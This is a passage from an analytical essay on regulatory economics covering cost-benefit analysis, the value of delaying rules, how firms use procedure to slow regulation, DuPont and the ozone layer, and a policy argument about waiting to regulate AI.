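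The more favorable evidence comes mostly from people who did the analysis. The economist Richard Morgenstern collected accounts of twelve EPA rules from economists who had worked on them. They said that analysis had reduced the cost of all twelve rules and increased the benefits of five, but that it mostly affected details, such as how strict a limit should be, and rarely led the agency to a different kind of solution.

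Lyman Clark (1987) reviewed 15 RIAs for the EPA in *EPA's Use of Benefit-Cost Analysis*. Together they cost about $10 million, and the changes recommended in three of them were worth more than $10 billion, a return of 1,000 to 1. But almost all of the gain came from two rules, one on lead and one on used oil, and Clark did not count the cost of delay. The EPA was also judging its own work. The report does show that analysis does not always weaken rules, since it led to stricter versions of two rules and looser versions of three.

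Analysis might change so little for several reasons. Statutes often require an agency to ignore costs or some of the benefits, and the EPA could take full account of its analysis for only six of Clark's 15 rules. Many RIAs are also poor. Ellig's team examined 130 major rules proposed between 2008 and 2013, and only 82 had dollar figures for both benefits and costs. Some of those figures were hard to believe. An RIA on catfish inspection predicted that the rule would prevent more salmonella cases than anyone had ever linked to catfish, because it assumed that catfish carry salmonella as often as chickens do.

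Agencies also seldom learn how accurate their estimates were. Morgenstern, in *Retrospective Analysis of US Federal Environmental Regulation*, notes how rarely anyone checks a rule's effects afterwards. OMB compared forecasts with results for 47 rules and found that benefits had been overestimated more often than underestimated. OSHA overestimated the benefits of its formaldehyde rule at least tenfold and the costs twofold.

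Hahn and Tetlock still want more analysis. They think its most important effect may be to discourage officials from proposing bad rules, which would not show up in most studies. They estimate that analysing and reviewing major rules costs roughly $100 million a year, excluding the cost of delay. They believe, but cannot prove, that analysis often improves a rule by more than that.

### A test for waiting

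An agency can compare what it loses by waiting with what it expects to gain from a better rule. Suppose that analysis delays a rule by *T* years, and that the rule would bring net benefits of *B* a year without it. Let *p* be the chance that analysis improves the rule, *G* the yearly gain if it does, and *L* the number of years the rule then lasts. Ignoring discounting, the wait pays if

p × G × L > B × T

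For example, if a rule is worth $200 million a year and analysis would delay it by two years, waiting costs $400 million. If the analysis has a 20% chance of improving the rule by $150 million a year, the expected gain is $30 million a year. Over 15 years that comes to $450 million, so the agency should wait. If the rule will last only three years, the expected gain is $90 million and the agency should act at once. The rule has to last a little over 13 years for the expected gain to cover the cost of the delay.

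A discount rate of 2% is enough to reverse even the 15-year result, because the agency loses the $400 million first and makes the gains later. At that rate, the gain is worth about $371 million today and the loss about $388 million.

The assumed gain of $30 million a year is close to what the evidence would allow. If analysis had stopped all 14 of the bad rules that Hahn and Tetlock identified, it would have saved $2.8 billion a year, or about $29 million for each of the 95 rules. But all 14 had an analysis and went ahead anyway. Analysis can also improve good rules, though nobody has a reliable estimate of how much that is worth.

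The assumed benefit of $200 million a year may be too low for a major rule. OMB estimated the net benefits of major rules from 1996 to 2006 at $53 billion a year or more, which is around $500 million per rule if there were about a hundred. EPA air pollution rules accounted for about half of the total, so most rules were probably worth less than the average. If a rule is worth $500 million a year, the analysis in the 15-year example would justify a delay of only about 11 months.

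The test also shows when a long wait makes sense. If an agency has good reason to think a rule is useless or harmful, *B* is zero or negative and waiting loses nothing. Waiting for the RIA also loses nothing if it is ready before the rest of the rule. The hardest cases are rules that are probably very valuable but easy to design badly.

### The cost of late efficiency standards

Few estimates exist of what delay has cost. One concerns the Department of Energy, which Congress told to set minimum efficiency standards for appliances and industrial equipment. By the time of GAO's *Energy Efficiency* (2007), the department had missed all 34 deadlines that had passed. It had issued 11 rules late and had not issued the other 23, some of which were 15 years overdue.

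The Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated that the delays for just four groups of products would cost the country at least $28 billion in lost energy savings by 2030, after allowing for the higher price of efficient models. The groups were refrigerators and freezers, central air conditioners and heat pumps, water heaters, and clothes washers. The laboratory did much of the department's analysis, but GAO thought it had taken reasonable care with the estimate.

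GAO could not determine how much of the delay was due to analysis. The department partly blamed a procedure it had adopted in 1996, which called for more complex analysis and more consultation. The laboratory's staff replied that the procedure had moved this work to an earlier stage without making it longer. A panel of 33 people who knew the program told GAO most often that slow review by the department's own lawyers was to blame, and most of them wanted the department to keep doing full economic analysis. The department's catch-up plan allowed 36 months for each rule, including about 16 for analysis.

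Some of the losses will continue long after the department issues its rules. A transformer on a power line typically lasts about 30 years, so an inefficient one that a utility installs during the delay may keep wasting electricity for decades.

### When waiting keeps a choice open

Waiting can be valuable even if nobody improves the rule's text, because new evidence may show whether the agency should regulate at all. Economists call this *option value*. Suppose a rule would make firms spend $1 billion on equipment that they could not resell. The equipment is equally likely to prevent $3 billion of harm or none, and a study due in a year will show which. If the agency acts now, the expected gain is $500 million. If it waits and acts only when the study supports the rule, the expected gain is $1 billion minus any harm that occurs during the year, so waiting is worth up to $500 million.

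The same reasoning favors early action when the harm is harder to undo than the rule. Suppose a rule costs $100 million a year and the agency can easily repeal it. Without the rule, there is a 5% chance of $4 billion in permanent damage over the next year, an expected loss of $200 million. The agency should issue the rule now and repeal it later if the study finds no danger.

In both examples, waiting has option value only because the study will produce new evidence, whereas an agency learns nothing about a rule that is sitting in a queue.

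An agency can also act on part of a problem and wait on the rest. In 1985 the EPA sharply cut the lead allowed in gasoline but put off a total ban. Tests suggested that engines built for leaded gasoline needed 0.04 to 0.07 grams per gallon to avoid damage, so the new limit of 0.10 was safe for them. The EPA got most of the benefits of the rule immediately while it asked for more evidence on engines and on blood pressure.

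### The case for waiting on AI

The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), a nonprofit research group, applied option value to AI regulation in comments to the White House. It argues that nobody knows how people will eventually use AI, so rules written now may ban useful products and miss the real dangers. In the meantime, agencies can enforce existing laws against fraud, discrimination and unsafe products. ICLE wants agencies to collect evidence before they impose what it calls irreversible costs.

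ICLE's model is a 2004 law on commercial spaceflight. Congress barred federal safety rules for passengers until 2023 unless a serious incident occurred. Companies still needed licenses and had to tell passengers about the risks and get their consent. ICLE credits the law with helping the industry grow and giving the government enough flight data to write sensible rules.

The comparison is weaker than ICLE suggests. Space passengers chose to take the risk, and the government kept its power to protect everyone else. Many people whom an AI system might harm will never have agreed to use it. The government also licensed every launch and could investigate accidents, so it could expect to learn while it waited. An agency that leaves AI companies alone and requires no reports from them may learn much less.

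Some regulatory costs can be reversed. A company cannot recover money it has spent on compliance, and an early rule may steer an industry in a bad direction for years. But a duty to report accidents is easy to repeal, while some harms from AI may be permanent. ICLE itself proposes that AI rules should expire unless the government renews them. This sensible safeguard also makes an early rule less risky, which weakens the case for waiting.

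ICLE also wants Congress to stop states from regulating how companies design and train AI models. This would spare companies from following many different laws, and ICLE points out that one state's law can in effect bind the whole country. But if uncertainty is a reason not to regulate yet, it is also a reason to be careful about banning state rules, because a ban would prevent the federal government from learning from the states' experience and might be hard for Congress to reverse.

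The test above does not settle whether ICLE is right. If AI changes so quickly that a rule will be obsolete in three years, better analysis has little time to produce benefits, and an agency with a useful rule should issue it soon. If the rule is likely to stay in force long after it is obsolete, as ICLE fears, mistakes will do more harm and analysis is more valuable. The answer also depends on whether an early rule would do any good, which is especially hard to estimate for rare catastrophes. ICLE's argument is strongest for detailed rules on how to build AI systems, and weakest for simple reporting duties that would supply the evidence it wants agencies to wait for.

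## What a firm gains or loses when a rule is delayed

In *The Regulation Game* (1978), the economists Bruce Owen and Ronald Braeutigam gave an early account of how firms can use administrative procedure strategically. According to Eads's summary in *Book Review* (1979), their basic hypothesis was that procedures delay adjustments to changing market conditions. If that is right, a firm that does well under the existing arrangements gains from a slow procedure even if it loses the final decision. Eads sympathized with the approach but, like Owen and Braeutigam themselves, thought the book's tests of it were inadequate.

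### The value of postponing a yearly cost

Suppose a rule would cost a firm *c* every year, indefinitely, and the firm manages to postpone it by *T* years. At a discount rate of *r*, the postponement is worth

gain from delay = c(1 − e^(−rT)) / r

Here e^(−rT) is the value today of a dollar paid *T* years from now, if interest compounds continuously. If a rule costs $50 million a year and the discount rate is 8%, a three-year delay gains the firm about $133 million.

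Delay may also prevent the rule from ever taking effect. If the rule starts after three years, the firm's payments from then on are worth about $492 million today. If the delay creates a 30% chance that a new government will drop the rule for good, the firm's expected gain rises by 30% of that, or about $147 million. Together with the gain from paying later, the total is about $280 million, which is 45% of what the rule would cost the firm if it began at once.

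In this example, three months' delay just before a change of government is worth more than three years at another time:

| Delay | From postponing the cost | From a 30% chance that the rule dies | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months, same government | $12 million | – | $12 million |
| 3 years, same government | $133 million | – | $133 million |
| 3 months, new government | $12 million | $184 million | $196 million |
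| 3 years, new government | $133 million | $147 million | $280 million |

The 30% should include only the chance that the delay adds, because a new government can also repeal a finished rule. The new government might instead make the rule stricter. A 10% chance that it would double the cost reduces the three-year total by about $49 million.

The example also assumes that the rule would otherwise last indefinitely. If the rule would be obsolete in ten years anyway, the chance of killing it is worth only about $63 million. The firm also gains less by delaying a single large purchase than by delaying a yearly cost. Buying $200 million of equipment three years later saves about $43 million, because the firm still has to buy it eventually.

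A rule's benefits to the public do not affect how much a firm gains from delaying it. If two rules would cost a firm the same, it gains as much from delaying one that would save thousands of lives as from delaying a useless one.

### What it costs to get a delay

Suppose the firm spends $10 million in all on lobbying, comments and a lawsuit. If the delay is worth $280 million, the firm breaks even by raising the chance of delay by less than four percentage points. If a change of government is unlikely, the delay is worth less, and the firm has to raise the chance by about seven and a half points to break even.

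Data on what firms spend to influence regulation are incomplete. *Corporate Political Strategy in Contested Regulatory Environments* covers 183 American electric utilities from 1999 to 2010. State regulators set a utility's prices after hearings at which consumer advocates, towns and environmental groups can oppose it. The average utility gave about $31,000 a year to state politicians' campaigns, and roughly $8,000 (27%) more when it had faced an unusually large number of opponents in its last price review. These sums leave out lobbyists, lawyers and expert witnesses, so they are probably a poor guide to the cost of a serious dispute.

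A delay usually helps the whole industry, including firms that did not pay for it. A small company with compliance costs of $1 million a year gains less than $3 million from a three-year delay, so it will not spend $10 million to get one. It may pay a share through a trade association, or hope that a larger competitor sues.

Sometimes the threat of a fight is enough. Groll and O'Halloran (2025), in *Delegation and Lobbying*, model an agency that proposes a rule and a firm that can weaken it through testimony, lobbying or legal threats. The firm's costs rise faster and faster as it applies more pressure, and the agency also suffers from the pressure. Where Congress leaves the agency enough discretion, the rule ends up with a strictness of

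final strictness = x_A − β / (2α)

where *x_A* is the strictness the agency wants, *β* is how much each unit of pressure hurts the agency, and *α* is how expensive pressure is for the firm. Suppose that *x_A* is 10 and *α* is 1. If *β* is 4, the rule ends up at 8. If *β* is 20, the agency gives up on regulating and the firm does not have to lobby at all. The model is about how strict a rule is, not when it takes effect, but an agency could just as well offer a later date to avoid a fight.

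### Effects outside the formula

The formula overstates the gain if the firm can pass the rule's cost on to customers. If it could recover 60% of the $50 million through higher prices, the three-year delay would be worth about $53 million instead of $133 million.

It understates the gain if the rule would also reduce sales. A firm that expects to lose $20 million a year in profits gains another $53 million from the same delay. The gain can be larger still if the rule exempts existing equipment, because a firm may be able to build a plant during the delay and avoid the new requirements for as long as the plant runs. If complying would have cost $10 million a year and the plant runs for 20 years, the exemption is worth about $100 million on the day the plant opens.

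Delay can also hurt a firm. If it keeps selling a dangerous product, it may have to compensate more people later, and it may lose customers who stop buying the product before the rule takes effect. Investment also becomes riskier while nobody knows what the rule will require. The firm may build a plant that does not meet the final version, or put off a project that would have been profitable whichever version was adopted.

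### Products that need approval before sale

If a firm needs an agency's permission to sell something, delay costs it money. The formula still applies, but *c* now stands for the yearly profit the firm is missing. A firm waiting to sell a product that would earn $50 million a year loses about $4 million in the first month and $133 million over three years. Paying lawyers and experts $5 million a year while it waits adds about $13 million to the three-year loss.

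In *The Effect of Uncertainty in Regulatory Delay on the Rate of Innovation*, Braeutigam (1979) gives the example of an invention that will earn $1 million a year once regulators allow it. At a discount rate of 10%, the invention is worth $10 million with no delay, $9.05 million with a one-year delay, $8.18 million with two years and $7.41 million with three. Longer delays and higher legal costs both make a firm spend less on research, because they make a successful invention less valuable.

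Braeutigam also found that a firm may prefer an uncertain delay to a certain one of the same average length. If delays of one, two and three years are equally likely, the invention is worth $8.22 million on average, slightly more than with a certain delay of two years, because an early approval helps the firm more than a late one hurts it. The difference is only about half a percent, though, and Braeutigam accepts that a firm may prefer certainty if an unexpected date would disrupt its plans.

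The applicant's competitors gain from the delay. Around 1960 the Southern Railway designed a large aluminum rail car, the "Big John Hopper", that carried grain more cheaply, and it proposed to cut its grain rates by about 60% from August 1961. Barge companies, which carried much of the grain, objected. The Interstate Commerce Commission, which regulated freight prices, rejected the new rates in July 1963 as unfair and destructive competition. The Commission approved them in August 1965, after two rounds in the courts. The barge companies lost in the end, but they had held up most of the rate cuts for four years. Southern used some of the cars at lower rates in the meantime, so it kept part of the benefit.

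### Firms that want a rule early

An ordinary rule can also be worth more to a firm than it costs. If the firm already complies, the rule may cost it little while raising its competitors' costs. Suppose that each year the firm would spend $5 million on the rule and earn an extra $20 million from customers who leave those competitors. A three-year delay would then cost it about $40 million.

Regulation's *What Makes Reform Happen?* (1983) points out that a new rule can create supporters, because firms it protects from competition will take part in later proceedings to defend it. Legislation can divide an industry in the same way. According to a commentary from FEE, a group that favors free markets, the power companies Exelon, PG&E and PNM supported the Waxman-Markey bill to limit carbon emissions, and all three produced a lot of nuclear power. The commentary shows that the companies stood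 to gain from the bill, but does not show that they supported it for that reason.

A firm may also want a national rule in place of many state laws. If state laws cost it $70 million a year and a federal rule would cost $50 million, every year of delay costs it $20 million. The firm would save this money only if the federal statute overrides the state laws, since otherwise it has to comply with both. It may like a weak federal rule even better, or a statute that overrides the state laws without regulating anything.

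### DuPont and the ozone layer

DuPont first tried to delay limits on chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and later asked the government to speed them up. CFCs were used as coolants in refrigerators and propellants in spray cans, and DuPont was the largest producer. In 1974 two chemists suggested that CFCs were damaging the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet radiation. According to *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997), DuPont tried to persuade Congress and the agencies to wait two or three years for better evidence. DuPont and other chemical companies spent $3 million to $5 million on research.

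In 1975, before federal agencies acted against CFCs in sprays, Johnson Wax, a maker of household products, announced that it would stop using them, and other companies followed. Oregon banned the sprays, New York required labels on them, and federal agencies then acted against most of the remaining uses in sprays. American CFC producers lost an estimated 20% of the world market. They had too many factories for the remaining demand, so they could not raise prices faster than inflation for more than a decade.

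DuPont had also spent about $70 million looking for CFC substitutes in the late 1970s, according to *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection* (Falkner 2005). It stopped in the early 1980s, when new studies predicted less ozone damage and the Reagan administration showed little interest in further limits. The substitutes cost more to make, and nobody would buy them while CFCs were available.

British scientists announced in 1985 that they had found a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. DuPont's own scientists concluded in 1986 that growing CFC production would do serious damage, and that September the company came out in favor of international limits. By then it had several commercial reasons to do so:

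- Its main CFCs earned little, while it expected the substitutes to sell for five to ten times as much.
- Few other companies had the money and skill to make the substitutes.
- It thought that strict American limits were likely if the industry did nothing.
- International limits would bind its European competitors, which American limits had left free in the 1970s.

DuPont's support for a rule depended on its terms and timing. *Du Pont*, a critical account by the campaign group Greenpeace, quotes the company's 1987 testimony that there was "no immediate crisis that demands unilateral regulation". The EPA wanted to end CFC production within ten years, and DuPont preferred 20 or 30. The company accepted the Montreal Protocol of 1987, a treaty to halve production by about the end of the century. In March 1988, days after a scientific panel reported that the ozone layer was already thinning over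 the northern hemisphere, DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs. By 1991 it was urging the EPA to bring forward the US deadline for ending production, and the United States moved that deadline from 2000 to the end of 1995.

DuPont later said it made the 1988 decision because of the scientific evidence. An executive told Congress that nobody had discussed the financial effects that week. Maxwell and Briscoe reply that the company had already decided in 1986 that its future lay in substitutes. Scientists were still arguing in 1986 about what had caused the ozone hole, so profit probably mattered. But the timing also fits the evidence that DuPont's own scientists had found. Both motives favored the same decision, and it is impossible to tell from the history which would have been enough alone.

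A firm that asks for a rule cannot be sure of getting the version it planned for. DuPont supported the rule, but in 1990 Congress taxed the extra profits that producers would make from scarce CFCs and limited HCFCs, the less harmful substitutes with which DuPont had hoped to meet up to 40% of future demand. Electronics companies, which bought the most profitable of DuPont's remaining CFCs, also switched to cleaning circuit boards with water or changed their production so that the boards needed no cleaning.

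### Predictions that evidence could refute

Researchers can explain almost any position a firm takes by finding an interest that fits it afterwards. To test the theory fairly, they should estimate what a rule would cost each firm before they look at what the firm asked for.

Firms in the same industry should then disagree about timing. The theory predicts that those that would have to change most will ask for longer comment periods and later compliance dates, and that those that already comply will not. If both groups asked for delay equally often, that would count against the theory. The ozone case offers some support. Falkner reports that DuPont and the French firm Atochem expanded their production of HCFCs, while the British firm ICI moved faster to HFCs, which do not harm the ozone layer. An American-based industry group warned against limiting HCFCs too quickly, while most European governments,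 with the exception of France, wanted an early end to some of the substitutes.

A firm is likely to fight a rule hardest just before it has to spend money it cannot get back, so requests for a stay should cluster before firms have to order equipment. Firms that have already bought the equipment should lose interest in delay, and some should start to defend the rule against competitors that have not. Efforts to delay should also increase late in a presidency if the next President is likely to be less strict, and decrease if the next one is likely to be stricter. The utilities' contributions are consistent with this timing, since they responded more strongly to opposition when regulators were close to reappointment. If requests for delay do not change around elections, firms probably value the chance of killing a rule less than the example above suggests.

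The same firm will probably respond differently to delay depending on how the law is designed. A company is likely to ask for more study of a rule on its existing products but quick decisions on its new ones, while its competitors ask for more study of the new ones. If existing plants will be exempt, firms will probably hurry to build before the rule takes effect. If a statute imposes a fixed requirement whenever the agency misses its deadline (a "hammer provision"), firms will probably stop seeking delay unless they expect that requirement to be weaker than the agency's rule.

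Groll and O'Halloran's model also implies that counting lawsuits can miss a firm's influence, because an agency that firms can threaten cheaply would propose weaker rules from the start. Researchers could look for this by comparing early drafts with published proposals, and by checking whether an agency's proposals become weaker after it loses a major case.

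## How firms slow a rule through its procedures

A firm can slow a rule by giving the agency more to do under each of its procedural duties, which include consulting certain groups, answering important comments, considering alternatives and supporting its figures with evidence. Few of these methods require the firm to say anything untrue. Most also help the agency when firms use them in good faith, which makes deliberate delay hard to prove.

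### Talks before the proposal

Long before an agency publishes a proposal, a company can call or visit the staff who are drafting it. The agency has no duty to answer at this stage, but it needs the company's information. Once they have published a proposal, many departments restrict private talks with outsiders or make staff record them, but few do so earlier.

In *The Politics of Ex Parte Lobbying*, Yackee, who also co-wrote the Interior Department study, examined 19 rules at seven transport agencies. All 19 began with an early notice asking the public for ideas, which gave her a list of interested people to survey. Her team interviewed 133 of them, and of the 126 who answered a question about private contact with officials, 49 said they had talked privately with them. She then compared what each person had asked for with whether the agency had moved toward more or less regulation by the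 time it published or dropped the proposal. People who had talked privately with officials had a predicted 82% chance of getting the change they wanted, compared with 58% for those who had not.

A firm that persuades an agency to drop a rule at this stage has delayed the rule indefinitely. Agencies withdrew seven of the 19 rules, and private contact seemed to help more on those (41 percentage points) than on the rules that agencies finished (18 points). However, two footnotes giving the underlying probabilities appear to be swapped. Only four of the 20 private contacts on the withdrawn rules came from businesses, while ten came from other parts of government. Businesses also rated their own contacts as less influential than the other groups rated theirs. The study is therefore decent evidence that private contact is associated with getting one's way, but weak evidence that firms use it to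 kill rules.

*Rulemaking in the Shade* (Wagner, Barnes and Peters, 2011), the study of 90 EPA rules on toxic air pollution that Pierce used against the Interior data, found a much greater imbalance. Industry had an average of 84 informal communications with the EPA before each proposal, while public interest groups had 0.7. The work before a proposal took four years on average, so industry and the EPA were in contact about once every two and a half weeks. That is not enough to overwhelm an agency, and some of the contacts probably saved time by supplying data the EPA would otherwise have had to collect. The count does not show which contacts slowed the work.

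Firms have good reason to start early, because an agency rarely changes a rule's basic design after proposing it. Libgober (2020), in *Meetings, Comments, and the Distributive Politics of Rulemaking*, gives the example of the Federal Reserve's rule on debit-card fees, which Corner Post later challenged. The staff decided to cap the fees and surveyed 131 banks to find the right level. Several of the Federal Reserve's governors had doubts about setting prices at all, the public sent 11,000 comments, and a bill to repeal the requirement nearly passed the Senate. The final rule still capped the fees, but at about 21 cents per transaction instead of 12.

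### Data that only firms have

Because some cost figures are available only from firms, a firm can delay the analysis by refusing a site visit, claiming its figures are confidential, or providing a total without the data behind it. The agency can survey the industry instead, but OSHA has to wait at least a year before it can send out the questionnaires.

A firm can also supply a figure that is too high. Suppose a rule would cost an industry $80 million a year and has no other large effects. If firms persuade the agency that the cost is $120 million, the rule needs a full RIA. At $190 million it also needs a statement under the Unfunded Mandates Reform Act, and above $500 million OSHA must have outside scientists review the evidence. To challenge the estimate, the agency needs the data that the firms have kept to themselves.

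An honest estimate can still turn out too high, as OSHA's own did for formaldehyde. Firms often discover cheaper ways to comply only once they have to. A high estimate is more suspicious if the firm refuses to explain it or gives its investors a much lower one.

### The chromium limit

Firms can withhold data on risks as well as costs. Hexavalent chromium, which workers breathe in during chrome plating, pigment making and stainless steel welding, causes lung cancer. In 1993, a union and the campaign group Public Citizen petitioned OSHA for a stricter exposure limit. Lawsuits followed in 1997 and 2002, and a court ordered OSHA to finish the rule by early 2006.

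*Selected Science* (Michaels, Monforton and Lurie, 2006) uses industry documents to reconstruct what chromium companies did in the meantime. The companies hired consultants to reanalyse a publicly funded study whose results they disliked. They also paid for a study of workers at four plants with relatively low exposure, the kind of data OSHA had requested several times. This second study found significantly more lung cancer than expected, at exposures well below the legal limit.

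The researchers then split the four plants into two groups and published them separately. Splitting a study can make a real risk look like chance. For example, if researchers expect 20 deaths among a group of workers and count 30, the excess is 50% and chance is an unlikely explanation:

(30 − 20) / √20 ≈ 2.2 standard deviations

If they split the workers into two equal groups, each has 15 deaths where they expected 10. The excess is still 50%, but neither group reaches the usual threshold of about two standard deviations:

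(15 − 10) / √10 ≈ 1.6 standard deviations

The industry used the first of the two papers to argue against a strict limit. OSHA received the second only after a journal had accepted it, and by then the agency had closed its record for the rule.

Some of this has an innocent explanation, but that explanation did not require the companies to keep the combined findings from OSHA, which had been asking for them. The German plants had measured chromium in workers' urine and the American ones in the air, which is a good reason to analyse them separately. Researchers also often wait for a journal before they release results. Lurie and his co-authors were not neutral, because he worked for Public Citizen, which had sued OSHA, but they could cite documents to support their account.

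The companies' share of the delay is harder to determine. OSHA issued the rule in February 2006, more than twelve years after the petition, and cut the limit from 52 micrograms per cubic metre of air to 5, though it had proposed 1. Much of the delay came before OSHA proposed a rule, when it had not made chromium a priority. By the end a court had set the date for the rule, so the missing study could affect how strict the rule was but could hardly postpone it.

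### Small-business panels

Some agencies must consult a small-business panel before they propose a rule. The panel has only 60 days to report, but the whole step takes OSHA about eight months, partly because staff must first prepare the material and find small-business representatives.

A large company cannot be one of the small-business representatives, but its trade association can suggest smaller members for the role. The association can also argue for a panel when the agency thinks none is necessary. The agency can avoid a panel by certifying that the rule will not have a significant effect on many small businesses. Opponents can challenge that certification in court once the rule is final, so a cautious agency may hold the panel anyway.

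Small firms often have a valid complaint. A compliance system that costs $200,000 is 10% of a year's revenue for a firm that takes in $2 million, but 0.002% for one that takes in $10 billion. A large firm may even prefer a rule that burdens its small competitors, in which case it has no reason to ask for the panel.

### The comment period

Once the agency publishes a proposal, anyone can send it unlimited material, and the agency has to answer every important point. In a 2010 article, Wagner called the resulting problem "information capture", in which a firm can gain control over a rule by supplying so much technical information that other groups give up trying to follow it and the agency struggles to keep up.

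Suppose a trade association submits 2,000 pages that raise 300 technical points. If each point takes one person two days to check and answer, the agency needs 600 staff-days. A team of five, the usual size at OSHA, would spend about six months on this one submission. The association's consultants may have taken just as long to write it, but the rule is delayed while the agency answers, and the association's members pay nothing to comply with it in the meantime.

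Most submissions are much shorter. Libgober collected 215 letters from listed companies on Federal Reserve rules, totalling just over 4,000 pages, or about 19 pages each. Agencies also have junior lawyers or contractors sort comments by subject, so staff answer a repeated point only once. A very long submission is therefore a serious problem mainly when it makes many different points that only a specialist can check.

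Firms also ask for more time to comment. The agency does not have to agree, but if it refuses, the firm can later tell a court that it had no fair chance to respond. An extension often adds a month or two. Libgober reports that firms frequently asked for extensions during rule-making after the Dodd-Frank reforms of 2010, and often got them. He had the impression that some requests were meant to stall, though he did not test this.

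Firms can lengthen the delay by asking for a later effective date. In 2012 Wells Fargo asked regulators for 12 months to implement one set of lending rules. It said the changes would require a lot of work from lenders, which was probably true. Other banks asked for a new proposal, and one wanted regulators to "go back to square one".

A demand for new analysis may take longer to satisfy than either of these. A firm can propose another alternative, submit a new study or point out that the baseline is out of date. The agency can reject the demand if it explains why, but after losses like the one over asbestos it may prefer to do the analysis. Important new evidence may also require another round of comments. If one letter led to three months of analysis, two months of comments and two months of answering them, it would delay the rule by seven months.

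### Requests to correct data

The Information Quality Act, which Congress passed in 2000 as part of a spending bill, lets people ask an agency to correct information it has published. Agencies generally aim to answer within two or three months, and a firm that loses can appeal within the agency. A firm can challenge a risk assessment this way years before the agency proposes a rule based on it.

The request does not suspend work on the rule, and courts have mostly refused to hear lawsuits under the Act. During a rulemaking, an agency can usually deal with the request when it answers comments. Its main effect is to take up staff time. If the same two toxicologists wrote the risk assessment and are now writing the rule, a request that occupies them for six weeks may delay the rule by six weeks. In a large office with other scientists available, it may cause no delay.

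### Meetings at OIRA

OIRA officials will meet any company or group that asks to discuss a rule under review. They must record who came and publish any documents they receive. A meeting takes little time, but it may prompt OIRA to ask the agency for changes or more data.

Haeder and Yackee (2015), in *Influence and the Administrative Process*, studied 1,526 final rules that OIRA reviewed between January 2005 and June 2011. Outside groups lobbied on 126 of them, about 8%. Haeder and Yackee used plagiarism-detection software to compare the draft each agency sent to OIRA with the rule it later published. In the lobbied rules, about 18% of the text changed on average, and the median was 11%. Each additional group that lobbied was associated with another 0.6 percentage points of change, and each additional meeting attended only by industry groups with another 2.3 points.

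Haeder and Yackee found no statistically significant link for meetings attended only by public interest groups, and they concluded that OIRA review may favor business. Their figures do not quite establish that, because the estimated effect of these meetings was about 5 points, more than twice the industry figure, but too imprecise to distinguish from zero. Public interest groups may have had as much influence per meeting as industry but held too few meetings for the effect to be detectable.

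The software measured how much text changed, but not whether a change weakened or delayed the rule. One of the researchers' examples does involve delay. The Food and Drug Administration was ending an exemption that let some asthma inhalers use chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Drug industry groups lobbied OIRA, and one of them asked for the exemption to end later for a widely used drug. The final rule gave that drug an extra year. No public interest group had lobbied on the rule. In the other example, a union representing judges who decide Social Security cases met OIRA officials and got a minimum yearly caseload removed from the rule.

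Lobbied rules may also spend longer at OIRA. According to the Center for Progressive Reform's *New Research Affirms that Corporate Interest Lobbying at OIRA Holds Sway*, 12% of the reviews that involved outside lobbying took more than 120 days. Haeder and Yackee found that groups were more likely to lobby on rules with longer reviews, up to a point. These findings do not show that meetings cause delay. OIRA probably takes longer over controversial rules anyway, and a long review gives more groups time to ask for a meeting.

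### What investors thought the lobbying was worth

Libgober used share prices to measure what firms gained from lobbying. He found the minute at which the Federal Reserve announced each of 52 proposed and 37 final rules under the Dodd-Frank Act, and matched the rules to the Fed's records of meetings and comments. He then compared each firm that had lobbied with the most similar competitor that had not.

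After the Federal Reserve announced a proposed rule, the share prices of firms that had met with its staff beforehand rose by about half a standard deviation of their normal movements. Their closest competitors also gained, but less, and the difference was worth roughly $1.5 billion to $5 billion in total. Firms that had commented on a proposal did no better after the final rule than their closest competitors that had not. This fits the idea that early meetings matter more than comments, though Libgober does not claim that the meetings caused the gains. Firms that expected to benefit from a rule may have been more likely to ask for a meeting.

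Libgober's comparison is a poor way to look for the value of delay because it detects favors to particular firms much better than favors to a whole industry. If a firm persuades an agency to postpone a rule for everyone, its competitors gain too, and most of the benefit disappears when he subtracts their returns from the firm's.

Successful lobbying can lower a company's share price. The CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How Corporate Lobbying Can Undermine Governance Rulemaking* describes a study of 25 corporate governance rules that the SEC finished between 2007 and 2023. More than 95% of the letters from listed companies supported management. When the SEC cited a company's letter in connection with a pro-management change, the company's shares fell by about 0.7% over three days relative to the market. Shares of companies whose letters the SEC had not cited rose by about the same amount. On a rule like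 proxy access, managers may therefore spend shareholders' money to get a delay that shareholders do not want.

### Petitions that agencies can ignore

Petitions for new rules are one way to test whether procedure gives firms as much power as critics fear. Anyone can ask an agency to make, change or repeal a rule, and the agency must answer within a reasonable time. Walters (2019), in *Capturing the Regulatory Agenda*, tracked all 290 petitions that three agencies responsible for consumer products, meat and poultry, and car safety received between 2000 and early 2016.

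| Who petitioned | Petitions | Answered | Estimated chance of success once answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industry associations | 72 | 42 | 52% |
| Public interest groups | 78 | 35 | 34% |
| Single businesses | 98 | 68 | 34% |
| Individuals | 41 | 30 | 20% |

Once they had an answer, businesses and their associations had about a 41% chance of success, against 28% for everyone else. But most of what they won was technical, such as a correction to an outdated requirement. Public interest groups that succeeded also got their answer sooner. Only 40 of the 290 petitions had led to a final rule by the end of the study. Walters concludes that business has quite limited influence over which rules agencies decide to make.

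The study also shows that a legal duty to respond does not always force an agency to do much. The agencies had not answered 115 of the petitions by the end of the period. The median answer took 573 days, and one petitioner waited more than ten years. A firm that hopes to tie up an agency's staff with petitions may find that the staff simply set them aside. Comments on a proposed rule are harder to ignore, because the agency cannot safely finish the rule until it has answered them.

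Walters did not study delay directly, and his three agencies did not include the EPA or OSHA. A friendly agency can also act on a petition quickly. In May 2017 a group of electric utilities asked the EPA to reconsider its rule on coal ash, the waste left when power plants burn coal. The EPA agreed in September and issued a final rule loosening the requirements in July 2018, 14 months after the request. Walters's three agencies typically took longer than that just to answer a petition.

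### British American Tobacco and impact assessment in the EU

A company can also campaign for more procedure in general, before it has a particular rule to fight. In *Working the System*, Smith, Fooks and colleagues (2010) studied internal documents that US lawsuits had forced British American Tobacco (BAT) to disclose, and interviewed people who knew the events. They found that from 1995 BAT worked with other large firms, partly through a Brussels think tank, to make the EU assess what its policies would cost business.

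According to Smith and colleagues, BAT expected four advantages from such a system:

- Officials would judge every policy in economic terms, with costs to business in the foreground.
- Companies would get into the discussion early.
- Officials would come to depend on companies for information.
- Companies would have a persuasive way to challenge both new and existing laws.

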